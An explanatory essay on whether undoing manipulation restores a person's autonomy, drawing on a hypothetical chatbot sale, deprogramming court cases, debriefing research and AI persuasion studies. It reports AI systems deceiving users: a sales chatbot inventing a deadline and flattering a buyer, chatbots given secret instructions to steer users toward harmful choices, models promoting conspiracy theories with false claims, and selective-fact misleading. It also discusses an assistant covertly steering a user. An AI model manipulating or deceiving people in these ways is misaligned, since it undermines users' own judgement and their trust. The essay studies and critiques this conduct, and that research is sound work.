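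Mara's friend can't observe what Mara would have believed without the chatbot's praise, so she can only guess how hard to push back with ridicule or praise of her own. Telling Mara what the chatbot did leaves the correction to Mara, though she may also misjudge how much the chatbot's praise changed her view.

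## Does the person's agreement show that autonomy was restored?

The friend can't observe what Mara would have believed without the chatbot, so she may hope to rely on Mara's agreement instead. Mara could have asked for help in advance. Perhaps she would have agreed if she had known the facts. Or she could approve afterwards, once she is back at 30%.

### Asking for help in advance

Suppose that last spring Mara told her friend, "If a salesperson ever sweet-talks me, get me out of it however you can." When the friend tells the story about the office, she is carrying out Mara's plan. Mara has much more say over what happens to her than if the friend had acted on her own initiative.

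But Mara asked for help against sweet-talk, not against every purchase her friend thinks is silly. If she had reached 70% by reading sound trials, her request wouldn't cover the story, even if her friend sincerely believed it did. "However you can" probably includes embarrassing her but not drugging her tea. So her request can authorize her friend to undo a manipulation, but it can't show that there was one or that her friend undid it.

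Mara may also withdraw the request, saying on the evening of the sale, "I know what I asked for, but this time is different." People can normally take back a permission they have given. Before listening to the Sirens, Homer's Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. Mara never told her friend to ignore a later withdrawal, so her friend has to decide whether the withdrawal is Mara's own decision or a result of the chatbot's influence.

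Mara's wanting the supplement now can't be enough reason to disregard her withdrawal, or she could never change her mind about anything her friend took for a sales trick. The friend should ask why she withdrew. If Mara says the offer ends tonight, her reason depends on the chatbot's lie. If she says she has decided she doesn't want anyone policing her shopping, her reason doesn't depend on the chatbot, and her friend should stop.

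Most people might side with Mara even in the first case. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities' *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent* describes studies in which ordinary people considered consent valid if the person was capable of autonomous decisions, even if this particular decision was not rational or authentic. The chatbot misled Mara but did not damage her ability to decide, so if people judge withdrawals the same way, they would consider hers valid. But the studies were about giving consent, and people may judge differently when someone made a request precisely because she expected to be misled.

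Mara could avoid part of the problem by telling her friend to ignore any withdrawal until the next morning. If the friend turned out to be wrong, she would have overridden Mara for only one night.

Manipulators can use advance requests too. *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977) was a California Court of Appeal case about parents who wanted to remove their adult children from Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. A former member testified that the group had taught him to blame his doubts on his own inability to do or appreciate what was right. Someone taught to think this way might sincerely ask other members to hold on to him if he ever tried to leave. How much a request counts therefore depends on how the person came to make it.

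### The agreement she would have given

If Mara never made a request, her friend might say that Mara would have agreed to the story if she had known about the commission. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) starts with cases where this kind of thought comes naturally. In one, a doctor gives an unconscious patient a blood transfusion because the patient would have agreed to it if awake. In another, you are about to step onto an unstable bridge, and I hold you back because I can't warn you, since we don't share a language and the interpreter hasn't arrived.

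Enoch considers two objections. One is that hypothetical consent is no consent at all, just as you can't quench your thirst with water that would have been there in other circumstances. The other is that it does no moral work, which he sets out as an argument:

1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
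3. If one thing holds in virtue of a second, and the second in virtue of a third, then the first holds in virtue of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch grants the argument as far as step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological effect would occur with any of them, solubility explains it better than the particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might agree because she is afraid of death, loves her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whichever reason she has, what matters is that she would agree.

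Enoch also imagines a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion commits her to refusing transfusions. Even if both patients have equally strong reasons to go on living, he is sure that there is some moral difference between the two cases, but he is not sure that it makes giving the second patient a transfusion wrong.

We can imagine two versions of Mara in the same way. One would laugh if she learned that her friend had shamed her out of a swindle. The other hates being managed and would rather lose the money. The evidence about the supplement is the same for both, but the friend is more blameworthy if she tells the story to the second. In Enoch's view, hypothetical consent can address non-alienation but not sovereignty. The story may fit the first Mara's deep commitments, but she still didn't decide that her friend should use it.

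The friend's appeal to hypothetical consent is also weak because the friend could have told Mara about the commission. I hold you back from the bridge without asking because I can't warn you in time. The friend has time to tell Mara, and once she knows, there is little need for the story.

Enoch thinks "if she had been rational" may be a worse condition than "if she had been conscious" or "if she had been well informed", because asking what a rational person would accept may already be asking about the reasons. The company could also use this condition to argue that a rational Mara would want the supplement and wouldn't mind a little praise.

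Hypothetical consent helps least when the manipulation may have produced the commitments we would use to judge what the person would agree to. Suppose the Christian Scientist's family believes that a manipulative preacher converted her last month. They will want the doctor to consider what she would have said before she met the preacher, while her fellow believers will want the doctor to consider what she would say now. Asking what she would agree to can't settle this dispute, because her answer may be different now from what it was before they met.

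### Approval afterwards

Mara's approval doesn't show whether her friend restored her judgment or replaced it, because successful manipulation also tends to produce approval. A week after the story, Mara says she is glad she came to her senses, but she was just as glad after the sale, when she thought she had found something good for her health. The company can therefore cite her approval as easily as her friend can. Beth, the philosopher in Mele's example, also approved of the values that the brainwashers had installed.

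Suppose the friend thinks it equally likely that she restored Mara's judgment and that she only replaced the company's manipulation with her own. The percentages in the two middle columns are invented.

| What the friend observes | How likely if she restored Mara's judgment | How likely if she only substituted | Chance that she restored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara approves the next day | 90% | 85% | 51% |
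| Mara complains the next day | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| A month later, Mara knows about both influences, is free to reorder, and still approves | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Mara's approval the next day is almost no evidence that her autonomy was restored, because she was nearly as likely to approve if it wasn't. A complaint would give her friend more information. If the invented numbers are anywhere near right, approval under the conditions in the last row is much better evidence. Those conditions add disclosure, time and freedom to go back, which can make her approval depend more on whether her autonomy was restored.

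The friend has to disclose both the chatbot's influence and her own. If she explains the commission but not why she told the story, she has tested only whether Mara still approves of the supplement after learning the facts. She also has to say that the people who laughed knew nothing about the supplement. Mara may then decide that she was wrong both to trust the chatbot and to let an office full of strangers change her mind.

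However, disclosing the flattery and the deadline gives Mara a good reason to return to her old estimate. If she stays at 30%, this shows that she can now stand behind her belief, but perhaps only because of what her friend has just told her, so the story may not have restored her autonomy.

In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, James Stacey Taylor argues that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy with respect to her decisions. If he is right, Mara's approval could have been autonomous before anyone told her the facts. Telling her would still be useful, because her reaction would show whether her approval depended on not knowing how it came about.

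Waiting helps test whether Mara's agreement is autonomous, because moods fade. If her doubts come from embarrassment, they should weaken over a few weeks, whereas doubts based on her old disappointment with other remedies should last. But people also get used to what they believe. After six months of taking the supplement, Mara approved of it wholeheartedly, so if lasting approval were enough to show autonomy, the approval the company produced would count as autonomous too.

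Freedom to go back matters because people often come to prefer what they can't escape, as when a prisoner stops wanting to travel. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences, and they are one reason Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, regards consent as both extremely important and often suspicious. Mara's approval is stronger evidence that her autonomy was restored if she can order the supplement again without her friend sulking or her assistant blocking the sale.

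### Deprogramming in court

In the 1970s and 1980s, some American parents hired "deprogrammers" to get their children, often adults, out of new religious movements. The parents believed that these groups had taken away their children's freedom of thought and that deprogramming would restore it. The parents in *Katz* wanted to use the staff of a Tucson organization called the Freedom of Thought Foundation.

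The law professor Richard Delgado defended intervention in *Religious Totalism* (1977). The Supreme Court of Minnesota drew heavily on this article in *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980), where it described "coercive persuasion", a term first used for what happened to American prisoners in the Korean War. In the court's account, a group controls its recruits' surroundings, exhausts them, and pressures them through peers and authority until they can hardly think independently. Delgado argued that such recruits never have knowledge and capacity at the same time. At first they can judge for themselves, but recruiters hide what the group is. By the time they find out, the group has weakened their judgment.

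If Delgado is right, neither a member's original decision to join nor her present wish to stay settles whether others may intervene. The Minnesota court cited him when it mentioned temporary guardianships that would move members to a therapeutic setting and let them return to the group afterwards if they wished.

The parents in *Katz* asked for something similar. All five of their children were over 21, but California law then allowed a court to appoint a conservator, a kind of guardian, for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". The parents' psychiatrist interviewed each of the five for about an hour and a quarter and reported childlike smiles, poor memory, and answers that seemed to come from a limited set. A psychologist saw signs of coercive persuasion in pictures she had them draw. The five said they had chosen their way of life, and one had left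 the group, thought about it for four days and gone back. After more than two weeks of hearings, the trial judge put all five in their parents' charge and said the parents' love had influenced him.

While the case was on appeal, three of the five gave up their opposition and accepted the conservatorships. The trial judge had ordered a parent to be with them at all times. Lawyers who had represented Barbara Underwood, the first to accept, said they couldn't tell whether she had acted freely. The appeal court later suspended the orders so that all five could associate with whomever they chose, and it presumed that the three had rejoined their parents. If the three stayed with their parents by choice, that is better evidence of real approval than anything they signed under supervision.

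The court dismissed the case for those three and canceled the orders for the other two. It held that the phrase about artful and designing persons might make sense for the loss of property but was too vague "in the world of ideas". It also held that the law didn't allow anyone to take control of an adult for treatment unless the person was gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide for basic needs such as food and shelter. Finally, it held that the orders violated religious freedom. A judge would have to examine the five people's faith to find out whether faith or coercion had changed them. In a footnote, the court recognized that a rescue could do the same kind of damage as the original manipulation, observing that someone can steal a person's beliefs either by coercive persuasion or by "summary legal action".

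### Susan Peterson's sixteen days

The court in the Minnesota case came closest to treating later approval as proof. In May 1976, Susan Jungclaus Peterson was 21 and belonged to a group called The Way. Her father picked her up from college and, instead of driving home, took her to a house in Minneapolis where deprogrammers were waiting. According to Justice Wahl's dissent, she was kicking and screaming as he took her to a basement bedroom. She curled up on the bed, plugged her ears and cried. She later testified that one of the deprogrammers had threatened to have her committed to a state hospital.

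Within two days of arriving, Susan was friendly and talkative. Over the next two weeks she went roller-skating, played softball within sight of two police officers, flew to Ohio, and spoke with an FBI agent without claiming she was being held against her will. Then her parents asked her to sign a paper releasing them from liability. She refused, walked outside, waved down a police car and went back to The Way. She sued her parents and the others involved for false imprisonment and infliction of emotional distress.

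A jury cleared the defendants of false imprisonment, though it ordered two of the deprogrammers to pay a total of $10,000 in punitive damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the verdict. It reasoned that The Way might have impaired Susan's ability to consent during the first three days, and that afterwards she was "like her old self". Her later acceptance therefore decided the matter for the first three days as well. The court held that parents who reasonably believe they are rescuing an impaired adult child from a cult are not liable for limiting her movements if she "at some juncture assents". It added that it did not endorse such self-help as a preferred alternative. (It also had to view the evidence in the way most favorable to the parents, so it did not independently establish what The Way had done to her.)

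The rule discounts Susan's refusal in the basement because the group might have produced it, but counts her acceptance after three days, even though deprogramming might have produced that. Her return to The Way and her lawsuit didn't cancel the acceptance, although she was free to choose by then. Wahl objected that later consent can't excuse what someone did earlier. Justice Otis, who also dissented, pointed out that a captive may assent from exhaustion, perhaps only for long enough to regain her composure.

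Susan's return doesn't prove that her faith was her own either. While she was in Ohio, her fiancé phoned her every day, played her tapes and songs from the group's headquarters, and begged her to come back, so both sides had worked on her. But her return does undermine the claim that her friendliness in the second week proved her autonomy had been restored, because she went back to the beliefs the deprogrammers thought they had removed.

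### Jason Scott's pretense

Deprogrammers could also mistake pretended approval for real approval. In the Ninth Circuit case *Scott v. Ross* (1998), Kathy Tonkin had left a Pentecostal church, but her three oldest sons refused to leave. She hired a deprogrammer, Rick Ross, who started with the two younger boys, aged 16 and 13, and succeeded by the court's account. He and his helpers then abducted Jason Scott, who was 18, and held him for five days while Ross debated the church's teachings with him. Scott pretended to be convinced and escaped. If he had kept up the pretense, Ross might have counted him as a success.

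Scott sued, and a jury awarded him $875,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages against Ross, two helpers and the Cult Awareness Network. A volunteer representing the network had referred Tonkin to Ross. The appeal concerned only whether the network was responsible for her actions, and the Ninth Circuit ruled that it was. Seven judges wanted the court to rehear the case, arguing in the later order in *Scott v. Ross* (1998) that the award had destroyed the network and threatened freedom of association. They were using civil-liberties arguments, which had protected converts in *Katz*, to defend the converts' critics.

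CESNUR's *The Crisis of the U.S. Anti-Cult Movement*, a report critical of that movement, says Scott changed his mind several times about the attempted deprogramming. He later settled Ross's roughly $3 million share of the judgment for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's time, according to Phoenix New Times' *What's $2.995 Million Between Former Enemies?*. If Scott's approval showed whether Ross had wronged him, the answer would have changed each time Scott changed his mind, even though the events of those five days stayed the same.

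### Whether there was anything to undo

Many critics doubted the diagnosis. In *Katz*, a psychiatrist who testified for the members said that without drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear, coercive persuasion was only a speculative theory. He thought the experiences that the parents' experts relied on usually accompany religious devotion. He was not a neutral witness, because he had previously testified against a law allowing guardianships over members of unusual groups. But the parents' experts had no standard diagnosis to offer.

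In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), a study of the Unification Church in Britain, the sociologist Eileen Barker found that about nine in ten people who attended the church's residential workshops didn't join, and that most who did join left of their own accord within a couple of years. A technique that fails so often is hardly irresistible. It might still overwhelm a few vulnerable people, but a deprogrammer can't assume that a particular member is one of them. Delgado's argument makes a mistaken assumption harder to correct, because a deprogrammer who is convinced that a member has lost her judgment can treat her objections as further evidence of the loss.

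Deception is easier to establish than brainwashing. Testimony in *Katz* indicated that recruiters for the Unification Church used another organization's name and didn't mention Moon until a newcomer had spent time with the group. In 1988, California's highest court let two former members, David Molko and Tracy Leal, take a similar complaint to a jury. They said recruiters had denied belonging to the church, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Groups Debate Impact of 'Moonie' Court Ruling on Mainline Religions*. A lower court had thrown out the suit, reasoning that judges couldn't analyze recruiting techniques without examining whether church doctrine was authentic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. But a jury can decide whether a recruiter lied about who he worked for without deciding whether Moon's teachings are true. Similarly, Mara's friend can find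 out about the commission without knowing whether the supplement works.

Deprogramming is a poor test of whether bypassing someone's reason is wrong, because much of it consisted of argument. Ross debated doctrine with Scott, and the parents' lawyers in *Katz* proposed food, sleep, books about coercive persuasion, and conversations with former members. Ross and his helpers wronged Scott most plainly by abducting him and locking him up, which would have been wrong even if every argument had been sound. Mara's friend, by contrast, left Mara free to walk away but gave her no good reason to change her mind. The deprogramming cases are more useful as a warning about diagnosing manipulation. The parents acted out of love and were sure that someone had taken over their children's minds, and some of them were prepared to confine an adult because of that belief.

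## Can manipulation be undone openly, and what should an AI assistant do?

Mara's friend would rarely have a reason to embarrass her if explaining the commission worked as well. Defenders of the restoration view and the second-wrong view could then almost always give the friend the same advice. Psychologists have spent decades studying whether explanations work, partly because they often deceive people in experiments and then have to undo the deception.

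### Telling people that they were deceived

Researchers usually debrief participants at the end of such an experiment by telling them the truth. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) tested how well this works in two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers then gave them false scores, good or bad, assigned at random. Even after the researchers thoroughly explained this, participants still judged their own ability partly by the false scores. Observers who had watched the task and overheard the debriefing also judged the participants' ability partly by those scores.

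Debriefing worked better when the researchers also explained how an impression can outlast the evidence for it. This generally removed participants' mistaken views of themselves. A likely reason is that people explain a result to themselves as soon as they hear it. A student who thinks she scored well may remember that friends confide in her, and she still has that memory when she learns that the score was fake. Mara may similarly have thought of her own arguments for the supplement. Her friend should therefore tell her what the chatbot did and add that it may have influenced the arguments she has thought of since.

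*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes a similar experiment. Participants read invented research, including case studies of two firefighters, which suggested that a firefighter's attitude to risk affects success in the job. The researchers then admitted that they had made it up. They report that two open methods reduced its remaining influence: training people to notice this bias and presenting them with opposing arguments.

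Debriefing is harder when the subject is political. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier experiments on misinformation about COVID-19 and elections with 1,827 people. False claims about vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with harmless material. Among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher. The debriefing may have removed about two-fifths of the effect, but that reduction could be due to chance. Debriefing worked more consistently for myths people care little about, such as the claim that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

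Clayton and colleagues then designed a stronger debriefing. Participants read a detailed fact-check soon after the false claim, then had to click a button affirming that they had seen false information for research purposes. In two experiments with 4,772 people in total, the stronger debriefing improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

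Clicking the "I affirm" button gives participants no reason to think a claim is false, but it may still work, because people like to be consistent with what they have just declared. If so, part of the debriefing's success came from an influence that bypasses reason, even though the researchers used it openly. Participants may also have given the answer they had just promised to believe without believing it. Clayton and colleagues call for research on whether the changes are sincere and lasting, and on whether one part of the debriefing would be enough.

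Other evidence suggests the effects of debriefing can last at least a week. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs and memories about the stories had declined, and the stories' small effects on the health precautions people planned to take had disappeared. Participants were also less inclined to believe new fake stories. They could have become better at spotting fakes, or they could have come to distrust news in general, which would be less welcome. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reports successful debriefing even after an experiment that gave people detailed false memories.

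### How much correction counts as success

Outside the laboratory, the person who corrects a false claim is usually not the one who made it, and has less authority to declare it false. When misinformation still affects people's thinking after a correction, psychologists call this the continued influence effect. They disagree about the effect's size, partly because they disagree about how to measure whether a correction worked.

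A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín, which combined 245 results from 75 studies, concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, and the margin of error included zero. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) criticize this analysis and argue that corrections do work. The *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends the original measure, which takes how far a correction moves people and subtracts how much of the misinformation's effect remains. On this measure, zero means that a correction removed as much of the misinformation's effect as it left in place.

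Suppose an explanation brings Mara from 70% to 50%. It has removed 20 of the chatbot's 40 points and left the other 20, so, roughly speaking, it would score zero. Her friend could fairly say that the explanation helped, since silence would have left Mara at 70%. But on the restoration view, the correction is only half complete. The average in the meta-analysis is therefore evidence against expecting a correction to return people to where they started, but it isn't a reason to keep quiet. It also doesn't show whether ridicule would have removed the other 20 points.

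### Arguing with an AI

A correction may also fail because it is too general. Someone who believes the moon landing was fake because of how the flag moves will get little from an article about rocket fuel. An AI model can answer the particular reasons a person gives.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it, while others chatted with the model about something unrelated. The discussions reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

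*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released a corrected version in September 2026, with 2,044 people in its main analyses, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

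For Mara's friend, the important question is whether these conversations worked because of their arguments or because people didn't see the persuasion coming. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first of its two experiments, 1,290 people rated their belief in a theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Their ratings started at about 80.

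| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| The AI argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 points |
| The same, but people know beforehand that it will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| The same, but presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| The AI aims to inform people and not to persuade them | 11.6 points |
| The AI keeps its answers short | 13.8 points |
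| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or arguments | 3.8 points |

Announcing the aim made little difference. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points or so, so openness may have weakened the effect somewhat, but most of it remained. Taking away the evidence and arguments weakened the effect much more, to about a third of its size. The AI then told more stories and appealed more often to the harm that conspiracy theories do.

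This is encouraging for open correction, because the method that engaged people's reasoning was also more effective. But the comparison with Mara's friend is loose, because the friend knows that Mara dreads looking gullible, while an AI telling stories to a stranger doesn't know what that stranger fears. So the friend's ridicule might work better than an explanation, even though the AI's stories did not.

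Most people in these experiments also went on believing. The second experiment had 903 participants and used the newer GPT-5.2. Of those who began on the "true" side of the scale and had the full conversation, 23% ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of those who discussed something else. A single tailored message without a conversation had roughly four-fifths the effect of the full exchange. Who delivers the arguments may matter less than one would think. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the method worked even when people thought the AI was a human.

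Arguments against a conspiracy theory are harder to find when little is known about the event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Discussing their own conspiracy theory with an AI left people's belief in it about seven points lower than discussing something else did, and it also worked better than reading a plain list of the known facts. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence than usual and more on arguing that people should wait for it. Mara's assistant could likewise point out that the chatbot never gave her any evidence, even if the assistant doesn't know whether the supplement works.

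One or two months later, the researchers asked participants about new events the conversations hadn't covered, and the results were mixed. People who had argued with the AI about the attack on Trump were less likely to suspect a hidden truth behind a second attempt on his life. But those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious than others about a later attack on a church in Michigan, although they scored about three points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

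### Reversing what an AI has just done

Nobody knows how the people in these studies came to believe their conspiracy theories, or what they would otherwise have believed. The experiments therefore show that open argument can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory, but not that it can restore what people believed before they were manipulated. Showing that would require measuring their beliefs before the manipulation, after it, and again after the correction.

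In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and instructed an AI to argue either for it or against it, with permission to lie. Afterwards, they told the people who had heard the case for the theory that the AI had misled them, and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims.

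| | Model without safeguards | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief after the misleading conversation | 13.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Fall after the correction | 19.2 points | 15.4 points |
| Final belief compared with the start | 5.8 points lower | 3.2 points lower |

One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after talking to the AI and fell to 10% after the correction.

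This is the best evidence that open methods can undo a manipulation completely, at least for a while. On average, people ended up more skeptical than they were at the start. If restoration means returning someone to an earlier belief, the correction overshot. But participants had also learned from the evidence in the second conversation, and fact-checking rated 91% of their theories as false. Ending below the starting point may then be no more troubling than Mara's reaching 10% after reading the trials. It would be more troubling if people marked the theory down only because they were annoyed at having been fooled. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

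It was also an easy case, because the people who told the lies corrected them minutes later, before anyone had bought anything or told a sister about it. Companies seldom admit after a sale that they misled the customer. Mara's friend has to persuade her that the chatbot misled her, possibly six months after the fact.

In a further experiment from the same research, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. So an assistant can mislead Mara without saying anything false. To correct her openly, it has to select facts fairly as well as state them accurately.

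### Warning people during the conversation

Mara's assistant could also speak up while the chatbot is still talking. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a tool for this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic, such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. Of these people, 238 saw a notice after its third reply that it might be manipulative. From then on, small labels marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve.

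People without the tool moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, and people with it moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less. Those with the tool weren't told how to respond. About 40% of their messages offered no resistance, and fewer than one in 20 challenged the chatbot's motives. They mostly argued with its advice or asked for something more specific.

The experiment tested prevention, so it does not show that disclosure reverses a manipulation. The researchers measured belief before the conversation and at the end of it, but not when the first notice appeared. Some people may have changed their belief before the notice and then changed it back, or they may never have changed it much. Everyone learned about the hidden aim afterwards, which lowered their opinion of the advice. But the researchers didn't ask them to rate the original belief again, so we don't know whether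 the people who had moved 15 points would have moved back.

The tool could also read the chatbot's plan, which named the tactic the chatbot was about to use. Mara's assistant won't have that advantage. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. A false countdown is fairly easy to check, but whether a compliment is manipulative may depend on why the chatbot gave it.

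The researchers argue that making people aware of manipulation is not enough to protect them. People who saw the labels thought much less of the chatbot's ethics and intentions, but their own intention to follow its advice weakened less. The researchers therefore want future studies to measure separately whether a person recognizes the manipulation, trusts the source less, keeps her beliefs and behavior from shifting, and is able to resist, and whether the chatbot stops or she leaves. They also warn of a "protective honeypot", a tool whose presence reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator. Sometimes an assistant's best advice to Mara would be to close the chat and ask a pharmacist.

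### Rules for AI systems

These studies suggest that an assistant can do a great deal openly to undo manipulation. Whether it may also act covertly depends partly on the rules its makers and governments have set. Two leading AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and the European Union has a law on manipulation by AI. None of these texts was written with counter-manipulation in mind, and they differ in how much of it they would permit.

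Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should take it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Businesses that use Claude may not have it manipulate their customers against the customers' own interests, for example through false urgency, and this rule would cover the chatbot's deadline. The general rule on manipulation isn't limited to influence that goes against a person's interests, so good intentions don't create an exception. A defender of covert neutralizing therefore could not rely on the words "against their interests" in the rule for businesses, even though bringing Mara back serves hers. Of the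 three documents, this one is closest to the second-wrong view.

OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits the assistant from steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. If Mara's assistant decides by itself that she belongs at 30% and quietly reorders her search results, it seems to be pursuing an agenda of its own, even if it means well, but if she has asked it to do this, the agenda is hers. The Model Spec also tells the assistant not to mislead users by false statements or by omission, though a user's explicit instructions can change this default. It therefore leaves some room for covert neutralizing at the user's request and very little without it.

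Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must materially distort people's behavior, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

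An assistant that secretly talked Mara out of buying a useless supplement would probably not break this rule, because it would do her no significant harm. For the same reason, the chatbot that sold it to her might not break the rule either, unless the pills were dangerous. (Older EU consumer law does forbid sellers to invent deadlines.) The Act's condition about what people would otherwise have decided doesn't distinguish the two cases. Mara would have bought the pills without the assistant, so it also causes her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. The condition doesn't depend on whether that other decision was itself the result of manipulation.

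| Rule | Covert neutralizing on the assistant's own initiative | Covert neutralizing at Mara's request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Ruled out if it bypasses her reason | Doubtful, though open measures she has chosen are fine |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Ruled out as steering | Some room |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Allowed unless significant harm is likely |

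A model won't necessarily follow its maker's written rules. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed four models to promote conspiracy theories and gave them permission to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, and about 41% of its supporting claims were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried in only 21% and more often argued against the theory. Both companies have since released newer models, but these results are a reason to check how an assistant behaves as well as what its maker has promised.

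### What Mara's assistant can know

Suppose Mara asked her assistant about the supplement on Monday and said she put the chance that it works at about 30%, because other remedies had disappointed her. After the sale on Wednesday, she tells it 70%. The assistant then has a dated record of her earlier judgment and her reasons for it. This gives it a clear advantage over her friend, who has to guess what she thought, and Mara herself may misremember.

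The assistant still can't calculate what her estimate should be now. Its record shows that her estimate rose by 40 points between Monday and Wednesday, but not how much of the rise came from the praise, the deadline or a conversation with her sister on Tuesday. To find out, the assistant would have to monitor nearly everything she reads and hears and keep asking her for estimates, which most people would hate. The record is also out of date if she has since learned something that gives her good reason to change her estimate.

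The assistant can make better use of the record by showing it to Mara than by using it to steer her. It could tell her that on Monday she put the chance at 30% because of her experience with other remedies, and that nothing in the conversation with the chatbot bears on those reasons. This gives her back her own reasons and lets her decide whether they still convince her. A friend who embarrasses her can only hope that she still has them. The assistant should add that 30% isn't necessarily right, or Mara may return to it merely because a machine reminded her of it.

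### What it can disclose

Some of the facts are easy to check. The assistant can reload the shop's page to see whether the countdown restarts, look for a notice about commissions, and search the conversation for evidence about the supplement. If it finds no such evidence, it can say so. It should be more careful about motives. Mara can verify that the chatbot praised her four times before asking her to buy, but it is only a reasonable guess that the chatbot flattered her to get her money.

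It should also disclose its own interests. If its maker earns money when Mara buys from a different shop, she needs to know this as much as she needed to know about the chatbot's commission. It should show her both the favorable and the unfavorable trials, even if this leaves her at 55%.

Openness also limits the damage when the assistant is wrong. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 sales conversations are manipulative, and that the assistant flags 90% of these but also 10% of the honest ones. These rates are invented, and better than any classifier achieved in the DISARM research. The assistant will then flag 45 manipulative conversations and 95 honest ones. If it tells people what it has noticed, 95 people read an unnecessary warning and can see for themselves that it doesn't fit. If it secretly pushes them the other way, it manipulates 95 people whom nobody had manipulated, and they have no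 means of noticing the mistake. A friend who misjudges one evening does this to one person, while an assistant with millions of users does it every day.

### What a standing instruction changes

Mara can give the assistant instructions in advance. As with her friend, these would cover manipulation, not every purchase the assistant disapproves of. She could tell it to hide countdown timers, hold any order over $30 until the next morning, and warn her when a seller starts praising her. None of this needs to be secret, and the overnight delay works even if the warning fails.

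The case is harder if Mara asks the assistant to act without telling her. She may know that she ignores warnings, and so ask it to put critical reviews at the top whenever a seller has been flattering her, without mentioning it each time. She knows the general policy but not when the assistant is applying it, like someone who asks her husband to hide the cookies and not say where. The assistant is carrying out her plan rather than imposing its own will.

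Even so, after a year Mara may have forgotten the instruction and think that reviewers have become gloomier. The assistant could prevent this by keeping a record she can open at any time and by asking every few months whether she wants to continue. It should also stop when she tells it to, or after whatever delay she has chosen. But a small label reading "critical reviews first, as you asked" would be better than any of these. When Costello and colleagues announced the AI's aim beforehand, the AI kept most of its effect, so Mara may still get most of the help she wanted with the label in place.

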